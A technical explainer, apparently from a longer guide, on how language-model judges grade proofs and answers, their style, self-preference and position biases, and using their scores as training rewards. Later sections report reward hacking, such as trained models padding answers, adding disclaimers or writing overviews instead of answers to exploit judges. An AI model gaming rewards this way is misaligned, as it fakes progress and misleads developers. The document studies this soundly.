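A judge that checked only whether the statements were true would give the polished proof a 7. To find the error, it has to test the inference separately, for example by trying the rule on other numbers. One more sentence would repair the proof, but that sentence contains the main idea, so the judge should deduct more points for leaving it out than for a minor gap.

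The scheme also has to allow for proofs that use a different method. Every prime greater than 3 can be written as $6k+1$ or $6k-1$, which gives $p^2-1 = 12k(3k \pm 1)$. Either $k$ or $3k \pm 1$ is even, so $p^2-1$ is a multiple of 24. This proof skips most of the milestones in the table, but it is complete, so it gets 7.

### Grading students' solutions

Even with a marking scheme, judges often disagree with experts. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, tested four judges on 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, covering 14 problems. The judges received typed versions, a reference solution and the points for each step. For comparison, the researchers had small open models answer the same problems in the role of a student. Experts scored both sets. These are the shares of answers on which a judge's score was at least two points from the experts' score:

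| Judge | Students' answers | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A two-point difference matters less here than on a 7-point scale, since at least some of the problems were worth 14 points. But when a second person rescored 50 of the students' answers, 82% of the scores were identical and none differed by two points. The judges' scores matched the experts' exactly on only 26% to 38% of the students' answers.

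In one case, a student replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$ and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. Gemini identified the error but gave credit for the later steps, scoring the answer 11 out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. In another, a student reached the right area of a triangle but skipped much of the required work. Gemini gave credit for the missing algebra as if the student had done it and scored the answer 14, while the expert gave it 9. A marking scheme could address both problems by stating when work after an error can earn credit and which steps a student has to write down.

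All four judges did better on the model-written answers, though DeepSeek did only slightly better. Tests that use only such answers can therefore make a judge look more reliable than it would be in a classroom. They are also weak evidence of how well it would grade a leading model's proof, because small models wrote these answers and tended to make mistakes that followed familiar patterns.

Untidy presentation doesn't explain much of the gap. Mao and colleagues took 72 answers that Gemini had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the logic. Gemini was still at least two points off on 89% of them, and some of the improvement on the rest may be due to chance. The MathArena team used similar rewriting on models' proofs before grading. Such rewriting can remove differences in presentation, but the rewriting model must not repair faulty steps.

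### What each aid adds

IMO-GradingBench tests how well judges grade proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 model-written proofs with experts' grades and asked judges to sort them into four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The best judge, o3, scored 54%, compared with about 25% for guessing, since the categories were roughly equal in size.

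Ma and colleagues tested each aid separately on 435 proofs from six contests. The table shows the average distance from the experts' score, in points out of 7, so lower is better:

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
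| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference solution alone reduced the error by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and the marking scheme alone reduced it by 0.6 to 1.5. Adding the reference to the scheme helped only o3, by an amount within the margin of error. Without either aid, o3 overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points. With both aids, it came within a point of the experts on 76.5% of proofs, while experts who graded the same proof came within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

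The comparison favours marking schemes somewhat, because the experts had used the same ones. When o3 used a scheme written separately, its accuracy fell. But Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *RefGrader*, where marking schemes had no such advantage because the experts had used only a general four-level scale. On proofs for 90 problems from IMO shortlists, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 1.76 points with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, and 1.58 with a similar reference solution. It fell to 1.26 when Gemini first analysed the reference and turned it into a marking scheme.

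These results are the opposite of those in FLASK and Lin's exam study, where the reference mattered more than the criteria. A likely reason is that a marking scheme for a proof already contains the reference's main steps, while a general rubric for correctness contains none of the answer. For Thai bar-exam essays, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that agreement among three judges fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading rules and to 0.47 without the model answer. The study did not measure whether the judges were right.

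The closest test to the polished proof above is *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which used 48 flawed solutions to USAMO problems, made by planting errors in correct proofs. It measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Two experts reached 0.76. The best of 14 judges reached 0.53 without a rubric or reference solution, and all 14 stayed below 0.70 with both. The average gain from the two aids together was only 0.06, and some small judges did worse because they couldn't follow the reference.

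Even with both aids, Gemini 3 Pro's scores were 1.4 points too high on average. Ospanov and colleagues reduced the excess to 0.3 points by having the model argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each argument was. Gemini's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already at 0.64, barely improved.

The main weakness of AI judges is in giving partial credit. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a judge with neither a reference nor a marking scheme could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well, but almost never gave an incomplete proof less than 3. Providing both doesn't always solve this. Luong and colleagues' own judge, ProofAutoGrader, uses a reference and grading guidelines, but *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that it graded 98 "almost correct" proofs as correct and only 13 as almost correct.

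Judges are more useful when only a pass or fail is needed. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a reference solution but no marking scheme for each of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, and counted a score of 6 or 7 as a pass. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 85.5% of the proofs. The open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, at about a hundredth of the cost per run. Failing every proof would have matched the experts 71.5% of the time, so these results are less impressive than they look. Requiring three cheap judges to agree on a pass made passes more reliable, but the experts had still failed about one in seven of the proofs the judges passed.

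### Proofs that a program can check

Sometimes the statement to be proved is false. One university-level problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) asked models to prove an "if and only if" claim about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the lowest total weight. One direction of the claim is false. Some models found a counterexample, but DeepSeek-V3, as a judge, took off a quarter of the marks because the question had asked for a proof. On a false statement in algebra, AI judges gave credit to "proofs" that human graders had scored 0.

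A proof assistant such as Lean avoids these mistakes because it is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It would reject the "4 × 6 = 24" step above and any proof of the false direction, regardless of headings or a confident tone.

The formal statement may still differ from what the author of the problem meant. If someone translated the spanning-tree claim with "if" in place of "if and only if", Lean could accept a valid proof of the true half, and the model would seem to have proved the whole claim. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) points out that people tend to trust anything labelled "formally certified", so they may not look for this kind of error. Someone who understands the problem therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original, including its definitions and conditions.

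## Test the grader for style bias

A proof assistant ignores headings and tone, but most answers have to be graded by a language model, so the test has to measure how much that model rewards style. Tripathi and colleagues' rewrites, LLMBar and FLASK's wordiness test each measured part of this. A full test has to check both that the score holds steady when only the style changes and that it falls when the answer becomes wrong, because a judge that is insensitive to errors can also have a low flip rate.

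*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can ignore changes in style and still miss changes in meaning. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of edits to formatting, word order or formality, so a test of stability alone would have made them look excellent. But their verdicts changed after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim broader or stronger. The edits were small, often a word or two, so the judges would probably notice a larger share of blatant errors.

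### Four answers to each question

The test compares four answers to every question: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong and plain, and wrong and polished. A grader can prepare and score them in four steps:

1. Take a plain answer that someone who knows the subject has checked.
2. Copy it and change one fact so that the main conclusion is wrong.
3. Polish both answers in the same way, without adding or removing claims.
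4. Score all four exactly as in real use, with the same prompt, rubric or reference answer.

Suppose the question is whether sound travels faster in water or in air:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Water, about four times as fast. | **Answer: water.** Sound travels about four times as fast in water as it does in air. |
| Wrong | Air, about four times as fast. | **Answer: air.** Sound travels about four times as fast in air as it does in water. |

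Real answers would be longer, with headings and lists in the polished versions. Let $a$ be the score of the correct plain answer, $b$ the correct polished one, $c$ the wrong plain one and $d$ the wrong polished one. Then

$$\text{correctness effect} = \frac{(a+b)-(c+d)}{2} \qquad \text{style effect} = \frac{(b+d)-(a+c)}{2}$$

The correctness effect minus the style effect equals $a-d$, the lead of the plain correct answer over the polished wrong one. If the style effect is larger, the polished wrong answer scores higher on average. If polish raises the scores of wrong answers ($d-c$) more than those of correct answers ($b-a$), it may be hiding errors.

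Calculating both effects for each question lets you estimate the uncertainty in their averages. With $n$ questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval for each effect is its average across questions plus or minus $2 \times SD/\sqrt{n}$, where $SD$ is the standard deviation of that effect across questions. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

Some of the variation in verdicts is random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that 13.6% of verdicts changed when repeated at temperature 1, a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. A grader should therefore judge some unedited answers twice, to learn how often verdicts change without an edit.

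### A pairwise judge and a rubric judge

The numbers in this example are invented. Two judges grade four answers to each of 40 questions. The rubric judge gives each answer up to 10 points. The pairwise judge compares all six pairs in both orders. For each pair, an answer gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie or contradictory verdicts, so it can score up to 3.

| | Pairwise judge, out of 3 | Rubric judge, out of 10 |
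|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Correct and polished | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Wrong and plain | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Wrong and polished | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| **Correctness effect** | **1.1** (0.8 to 1.4) | **3.5** (2.8 to 4.2) |
| **Style effect** | **0.9** (0.6 to 1.2) | **0.9** (0.4 to 1.4) |
| Wrong plain answer beats correct plain one | 15% | 10% |
| Wrong polished answer beats correct plain one | 50% | 15% |

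For the rubric judge, the style effect is (7.6 + 4.4 − 7.0 − 3.2)/2, or 0.9 points. If the effect's standard deviation across questions is 1.5, the margin is 2 × 1.5/√40, or about 0.5. The other intervals assume standard deviations of 2.2 for the rubric judge's correctness effect and 0.8 for both of the pairwise judge's effects. The last two rows count each tie as half.

Both style effects are 0.9, but the scales differ. Polish raises the pairwise judge's scores about four-fifths as much as correctness does, and the rubric judge's scores about a quarter as much. Even this comparison can overstate a pairwise judge's style bias. A judge that always preferred correct answers, and used polish only to choose between equally correct ones, would give the four answers 2, 3, 0 and 1 points. Its style effect would still be half its correctness effect.

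The last two rows allow a fairer comparison. Polishing the wrong answer raised the pairwise judge's error rate from 15% to 50% and the rubric judge's from 10% to 15%. With 40 questions, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points for an error rate of 50% and 11 for an error rate of 15%. The difference between the judges is probably real, but the rubric judge's small increase could be due to chance.

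The formulas also work for each criterion separately. If the rubric judge's extra 0.9 points came from a readability criterion, the judge followed the rubric, and the rubric's author can reduce that criterion's weight. If the points came from the accuracy criterion, the judge applied that criterion wrongly.

### Check that the rewrite changed only the style

The test doesn't isolate style bias if the polished answer also contains more information or makes stronger claims. Models often make such changes when asked to polish an answer. In Chen and colleagues' first attempt at padding, the model inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something about the evidence. In 31 of 46 cases, most annotators thought the padded sentence claimed more than the original. Three revisions of the prompt did not solve the problem. A program that searched for a fixed list of such phrases reduced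 the number to 5 of 46.

A grader can combine a similar program with human checks:

- List the claims in each version and make sure that every claim in one appears in the other.
- Have a program compare the numbers, names and dates, and look for changes to words such as "may", "usually" and "all".
- Show both versions to someone who does not know which is the rewrite, and ask whether either claims more.
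- Discard any pair on which the reviewers disagree.

Chen and colleagues' three annotators agreed at least 97% of the time about changes to formatting, formality and word order, but much less about added description. One usually thought a more precise description changed the claim, and the other two almost never did. It is therefore safer to test formatting and tone first, and length separately.

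Confidence needs particular care because judges often overlooked changes to it. Their verdicts changed after 21% of edits that removed a hedge such as "probably", compared with 45% of edits that extended a claim to a new domain. A test of confident tone should use questions whose answers are certain, so that the cautious and confident versions are equally justified.

The model that polishes the answers should come from a different family than the judge. Otherwise, a judge that favours text from its own family could appear to be rewarding style. Chen and colleagues used separate model families to write, check and judge the edits.

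Formatting can also make an answer easier to read, and you may want the grader to reward that. Soumik had two people compare 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose. The two readers chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, so most of their preference went beyond what these readers found useful. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

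### Naming a criterion does not isolate it

A judge can fail to assess correctness and style separately even when the rubric lists them separately. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested this with Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with GPT-4's. They changed the prompt so that the judge first compared the answers on five criteria, which it was told not to mix, and then gave an overall verdict.

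They then calculated how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores. The table shows average Pearson correlations for four judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations are weaker evidence of style bias than they first appear, because they are between whole models and don't show that style decided any single verdict. The models also ranged from versions of GPT to one with only 125 million parameters, which would do badly on nearly everything. Such a wide range raises most of the correlations.

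The style scores are still suspicious. The prompt described good style as varied and conversational, without long lists, generic introductions or "pat summaries". One small tuned model gave answers that the researchers call verbose, didactic and blandly polite, yet it ranked above GPT-4 overall. The style ranking matched the overall ranking exactly, so the model also ranked above GPT-4 for style. The judge probably based its style scores on its general impression of each answer.

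In a second experiment, the researchers altered every answer from the top-ranked model in one of four ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making the vocabulary bland and repetitive lowered the model's score by 8%, and changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

Compression may have removed useful detail, even though the instructions were to keep every claim. A penalty seven times as large for sarcasm as for an important error is hard to justify, even though sarcasm is a real fault in an assistant and one wrong fact may leave most of a long answer useful.

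Later results suggest that separate criteria remain a problem, although nobody has repeated the same experiment with the newest judges. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much of the variation in judges' overall verdicts can be explained by their own criterion scores, when those scores are weighted to fit the verdicts as closely as possible. The share ranges from 10% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to 74% for GPT-4o mini. A high share doesn't rule out style bias, because the criterion scores may themselves reflect style. GPT-4o mini was also the judge that marked down sarcasm so heavily.

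Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression affects the scores for separate qualities. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that judges often confuse fluency with relevance. *LLM Judges as Raters* found a halo in the essay scores of 12 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, when they scored all the qualities in one reply. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved the halo. Trained human raters show it too, and the study found no credible evidence that the judges' halo was stronger.

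Adding criteria to a prompt may make matters worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, argues that each added criterion creates more opportunities for interference. The order of the criteria can also affect scores. When Xu and colleagues moved a criterion within the list, its average score changed by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* mainly uses one request per criterion to avoid halo effects, but Dev and colleagues often found that a single prompt covering all the criteria was at least as accurate. A grader can settle this for a particular judge by running the four-answer test both ways and comparing the style effect on the accuracy criterion. Separate requests can't remove the effect entirely, because the judge still reads the polished answer each time.

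### Padding, in 2023 and since

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of style bias, the repeated-list test. They had GPT-4 rephrase the numbered lists in 23 answers without adding information. They then put each rephrased list before the original, so a five-item list became ten items that made each point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer answer.

Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two. All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they probably weren't choosing at random. But the test only measured whether the judges rewarded padding, so it doesn't show whether they would notice an error.

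Soumik ran a comparable test with newer judges, using 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but supposedly no better. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
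| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |

In a separate set of pairs where the shorter answer had been cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude's preference for brevity therefore didn't stop it from detecting missing content.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It tested 21 judges, some released as recently as March 2026, on the ordinary answers in MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. For Llama 3.3 it was 0.0011, although the same model strongly favoured longer answers in Soumik's test.

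The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement. The correlation can also hide a reward for length if the longer answers have other faults. Soumik's test changed the length deliberately, so it is better evidence about padding, but it covers fewer and older judges.

### Favouring the judge's own family

A judge can also favour answers written in a familiar style. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether this bias persists when the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a particular test, so that they could count how often a judge wrongly passed an answer.

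The measure divides the judge's rate of wrong passes on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failed answers and 2% of failed answers from unrelated models, the ratio is 3. On programming tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's overall accuracy on these tests was 97%, so its ratio of 20 probably compares two low error rates. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. When the researchers compared answers that were similarly hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most judges' ratios were only slightly above 1, and only two were clearly above it.

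On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain, and the smallest Gemma judge scored its own about 11 points higher. Llama 4 Maverick did not favour its own answers. These figures compare each judge with a majority vote of five judges from different model families, so they measure disagreement with other models, not with physicians. Still, 4.6 points could change the order of two leading models.

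Judges showed more self-preference on criteria with negative points and on those about communication and emergency referrals. This complicates the earlier advice to deduct points for errors, since a judge may be less likely to find errors in answers from its own model family. The deductions are still useful, but a judge from another family should apply them.

Self-preference was significantly stronger with pairwise preference than with rubrics. A vote among judges from several model families reduced it further but didn't remove it. Removing criteria on which judges often disagreed also helped, but automatic removal could also discard difficult, important ones. More reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on the simple instructions. The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from a family that isn't being compared.

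### Favouring scores in certain positions

The order of the score descriptions in a rubric can influence a judge, just as the layout of an answer can. To measure this, Xu and colleagues rotated the five descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no preference would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-oss-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time, while GPT-oss-120B showed almost no preference.

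These differences can affect which answer wins. Averaging the scores over ten rotated orders, instead of using a single fixed order, changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. A consistent preference for a position doesn't explain all of these changes, because even GPT-oss-120B's top choice changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. A small change in scores is enough to reorder answers that are nearly tied.

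Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples of a low and a high score reduced the bias by about a third. When using different orders improved a judge's agreement with people, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. The orders can be random. Scales with three or five scores tended to produce less position bias than those with two or nine.

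In the four-answer test, a fixed preference for high scores would raise all four scores and largely cancel out of both effects. It can still hide a difference between answers by pushing several to the same score. The grader should therefore use the same set of orders for all four answers.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

Researchers often validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with human preferences. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. This shows that GPT-4 could predict the experts' preferences, but not that those preferences were correct.

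Suppose that in 100 pairs, the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is polished, and human raters choose the polished answer in 60. A judge that always chooses the polished answer will agree with the raters more often than a judge that always chooses the correct one (60% versus 40%), so it will look better even though it is always wrong. Real raters can make a similar mistake. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, even though those answers contained the most.

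Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only surface features reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge can therefore agree with people much of the time without knowing which answer is right. This doesn't show that style caused those votes, because better answers may also look different.

Trying to remove a dataset's bias toward long answers can create a bias toward short ones. RewardBench limited the length of its preferred answers so that judges couldn't succeed by choosing the longer one. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs, which would give an advantage to a judge biased toward short answers.

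Agreement with preferences also conceals large differences in judges' ability to recognise correct answers. Norman and colleagues compared the same judges on MT-Bench's human votes and on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness:

| Judge | Agreement with MT-Bench votes | Agreement with JudgeBench labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
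| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 84.1% | 66.4% |

On MT-Bench the four judges are within two percentage points of each other, but on JudgeBench the gap is 30 points. JudgeBench's questions are harder, so part of the gap comes from differences in ability rather than in resistance to style. Someone who chose a judge by its agreement with human votes could still easily pick Llama over GPT-4o, or see little reason to pay for Claude.

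Human ratings are still the best evidence about qualities that depend on the reader, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind. For correctness, labelers need to check the answers, ideally against a reference and with polished formatting removed.

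## Use the scores to train a model

A judge that favours polish ranks some answers in the wrong order. This does more harm when a developer trains a model on the judge's scores, because the model can learn to write whatever the judge overrates.

### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning changes a model so that it becomes more likely to write answers with high scores, which researchers call rewards. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps hundreds of times:

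1. The model writes several answers, often 8 or 16, to each question in a batch.
2. A judge checks each answer against the question's rubric, and a program combines the verdicts into one reward, usually with a weighted sum like HealthBench's.
3. The program compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

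The third step uses this formula, where SD is the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{SD}(R)}$$

Suppose a model writes four equally good answers, two of which end with a summary. The judge has a slight bias toward summaries and scores those two 0.55 and the others 0.50. In an evaluation, a bias of 0.05 matters only when models are nearly tied. In training, however, the rewards have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so $A$ is +1 for the answers with summaries and −1 for the others. These values of $A$ would be the same if two answers were right, with rewards of 0.9, and two were wrong, with rewards of 0.1.

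Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores removes the size of the differences between them. When the answers differ only in style, a slight preference for one style therefore influences the model as much as a large difference in correctness would. For example, if the grader slightly prefers answers with summaries, the next batch contains more summaries, and the process repeats until nearly every answer has one. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score should measure.

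### What rubric rewards improved

Rubrics can still be much better rewards than overall scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. When the judge was given a rubric, it used the whole rubric to give one score from 1 to 10.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
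|---|---|
| None (the model learned to copy expert answers) | 20.4% |
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone improved on the plain overall score by almost as much as a rubric alone, and using both worked best. Rubrics that a model derived from reference answers did about as well as those the physicians wrote.

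In their main experiments, GPT-4o mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the improvement there could come from learning that judge's quirks. They also tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions where a polished explanation doesn't raise the score. Rubric rewards raised accuracy there by up to 7% relative to training on overall scores, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that the model had become more capable.

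*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested rubric rewards on 130,000 everyday instructions. A 72-billion-parameter model read weaker models' attempts at each instruction and wrote a checklist of ways to fail. It then scored two new answers on every item, with help from small programs for items such as word counts. These scores on named criteria determined which answer was preferred, and direct preference optimisation trained a model to make that answer more likely relative to the other.

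The researchers compared this with a reward model that had learned from preferences, and with overall scores from the same 72-billion-parameter judge:

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklists | Reward model | Overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 28.8 |

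Training with checklists worked best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which check whether an answer meets the instruction's requirements, while the reward model worked best on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use overall pairwise preference. Each method therefore did best on the tests that most resembled its reward. On the version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length, the reward model's lead shrank from 8.6 points to 4.4, so about half of that lead seems to have come from length.

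In early trials, the model sometimes engaged in reward hacking by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that required a direct answer without unnecessary material.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Reward hacking can happen because the judge gives credit wrongly or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions and another on science questions, first with GPT-4o mini as the judge and then with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers but did not influence the training.

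They first compared several possible judges with the panel's majority verdict on the original model's answers. In a wrong credit, the judge marks a criterion as met and the panel disagrees, while a wrong refusal is the reverse. The figures are shares of all verdicts:

| Judge | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong refusals, medicine | Wrong credits, science | Wrong refusals, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
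| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Wrong credits are more dangerous in training because they reward a shortcut the model can repeat. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

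Before training, the judge, GPT-4o mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria, but 39% of the first new credits were wrong. The first figure covers all verdicts, while the second covers only new credits. Developers see new credits as progress, so a judge's ordinary error rate can badly understate how much of that progress is false. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same pattern with this judge.

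The false progress hurt the model's performance on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge still improved on the original model, but training for longer made the model worse.

The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge assumed something that the answer did not say, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the exact claim. The strong judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits as the weak one, divided among the three groups in almost the same proportions. The earlier advice on wording criteria should therefore help with either judge, though the study did not test this.

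### When the rubric rewards the wrong things

The problem persisted even with accurate grading. On 500 questions, the panel of three judges compared the original model with the medical model that GPT-OSS-120B had helped to train. The panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but favoured the original on 78.4% when it did not. Excluding ties, the majority verdict switched from the trained model to the original on 304 of 432 questions when the rubric was removed.

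The panel also rated the answers without the rubric on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by mostly rewarding answers for what they included. Criteria of that kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors and other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The largest increase was for criteria about safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any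 answer. The share of those met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, compared with a rise from 21.1% to 33.7% for criteria that required a specific factual claim.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. The researchers did not train a second model with more weight on errors and compare the two. Length, the number of claims and the presence-based scores rose together, so we can't tell which of them lowered quality. Each configuration also had only one training run.

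Factual correctness may have dropped mainly because the trained model made more claims. Answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to those criteria (a correlation of −0.008). The panel's instructions based the factual score on the number of false claims, with the lowest score for five or more, so a longer answer with the same error rate would score lower.

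The judges without a rubric were not a neutral standard either. Their instructions told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is sensible but makes a verdict against the trained model more likely. The researchers had checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria but not on overall preferences.

Such verdicts can depend heavily on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also trained models with rubric rewards, then had two judges compare their answers with the untrained model's without seeing a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%, so at least one of the judges must be very poor at assessing science answers.

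### Penalties that extra points can't offset

The same study tested one possible cause by changing only how the criteria were combined into a reward. With an ordinary weighted sum, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on general criteria, which physicians wrote and the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both general criteria for that case.

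A weighted sum, like an average of skill scores, lets an answer make up for missing an important point by earning easy ones. The researchers showed this before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A developer can run this kind of test on any rubric with little effort.

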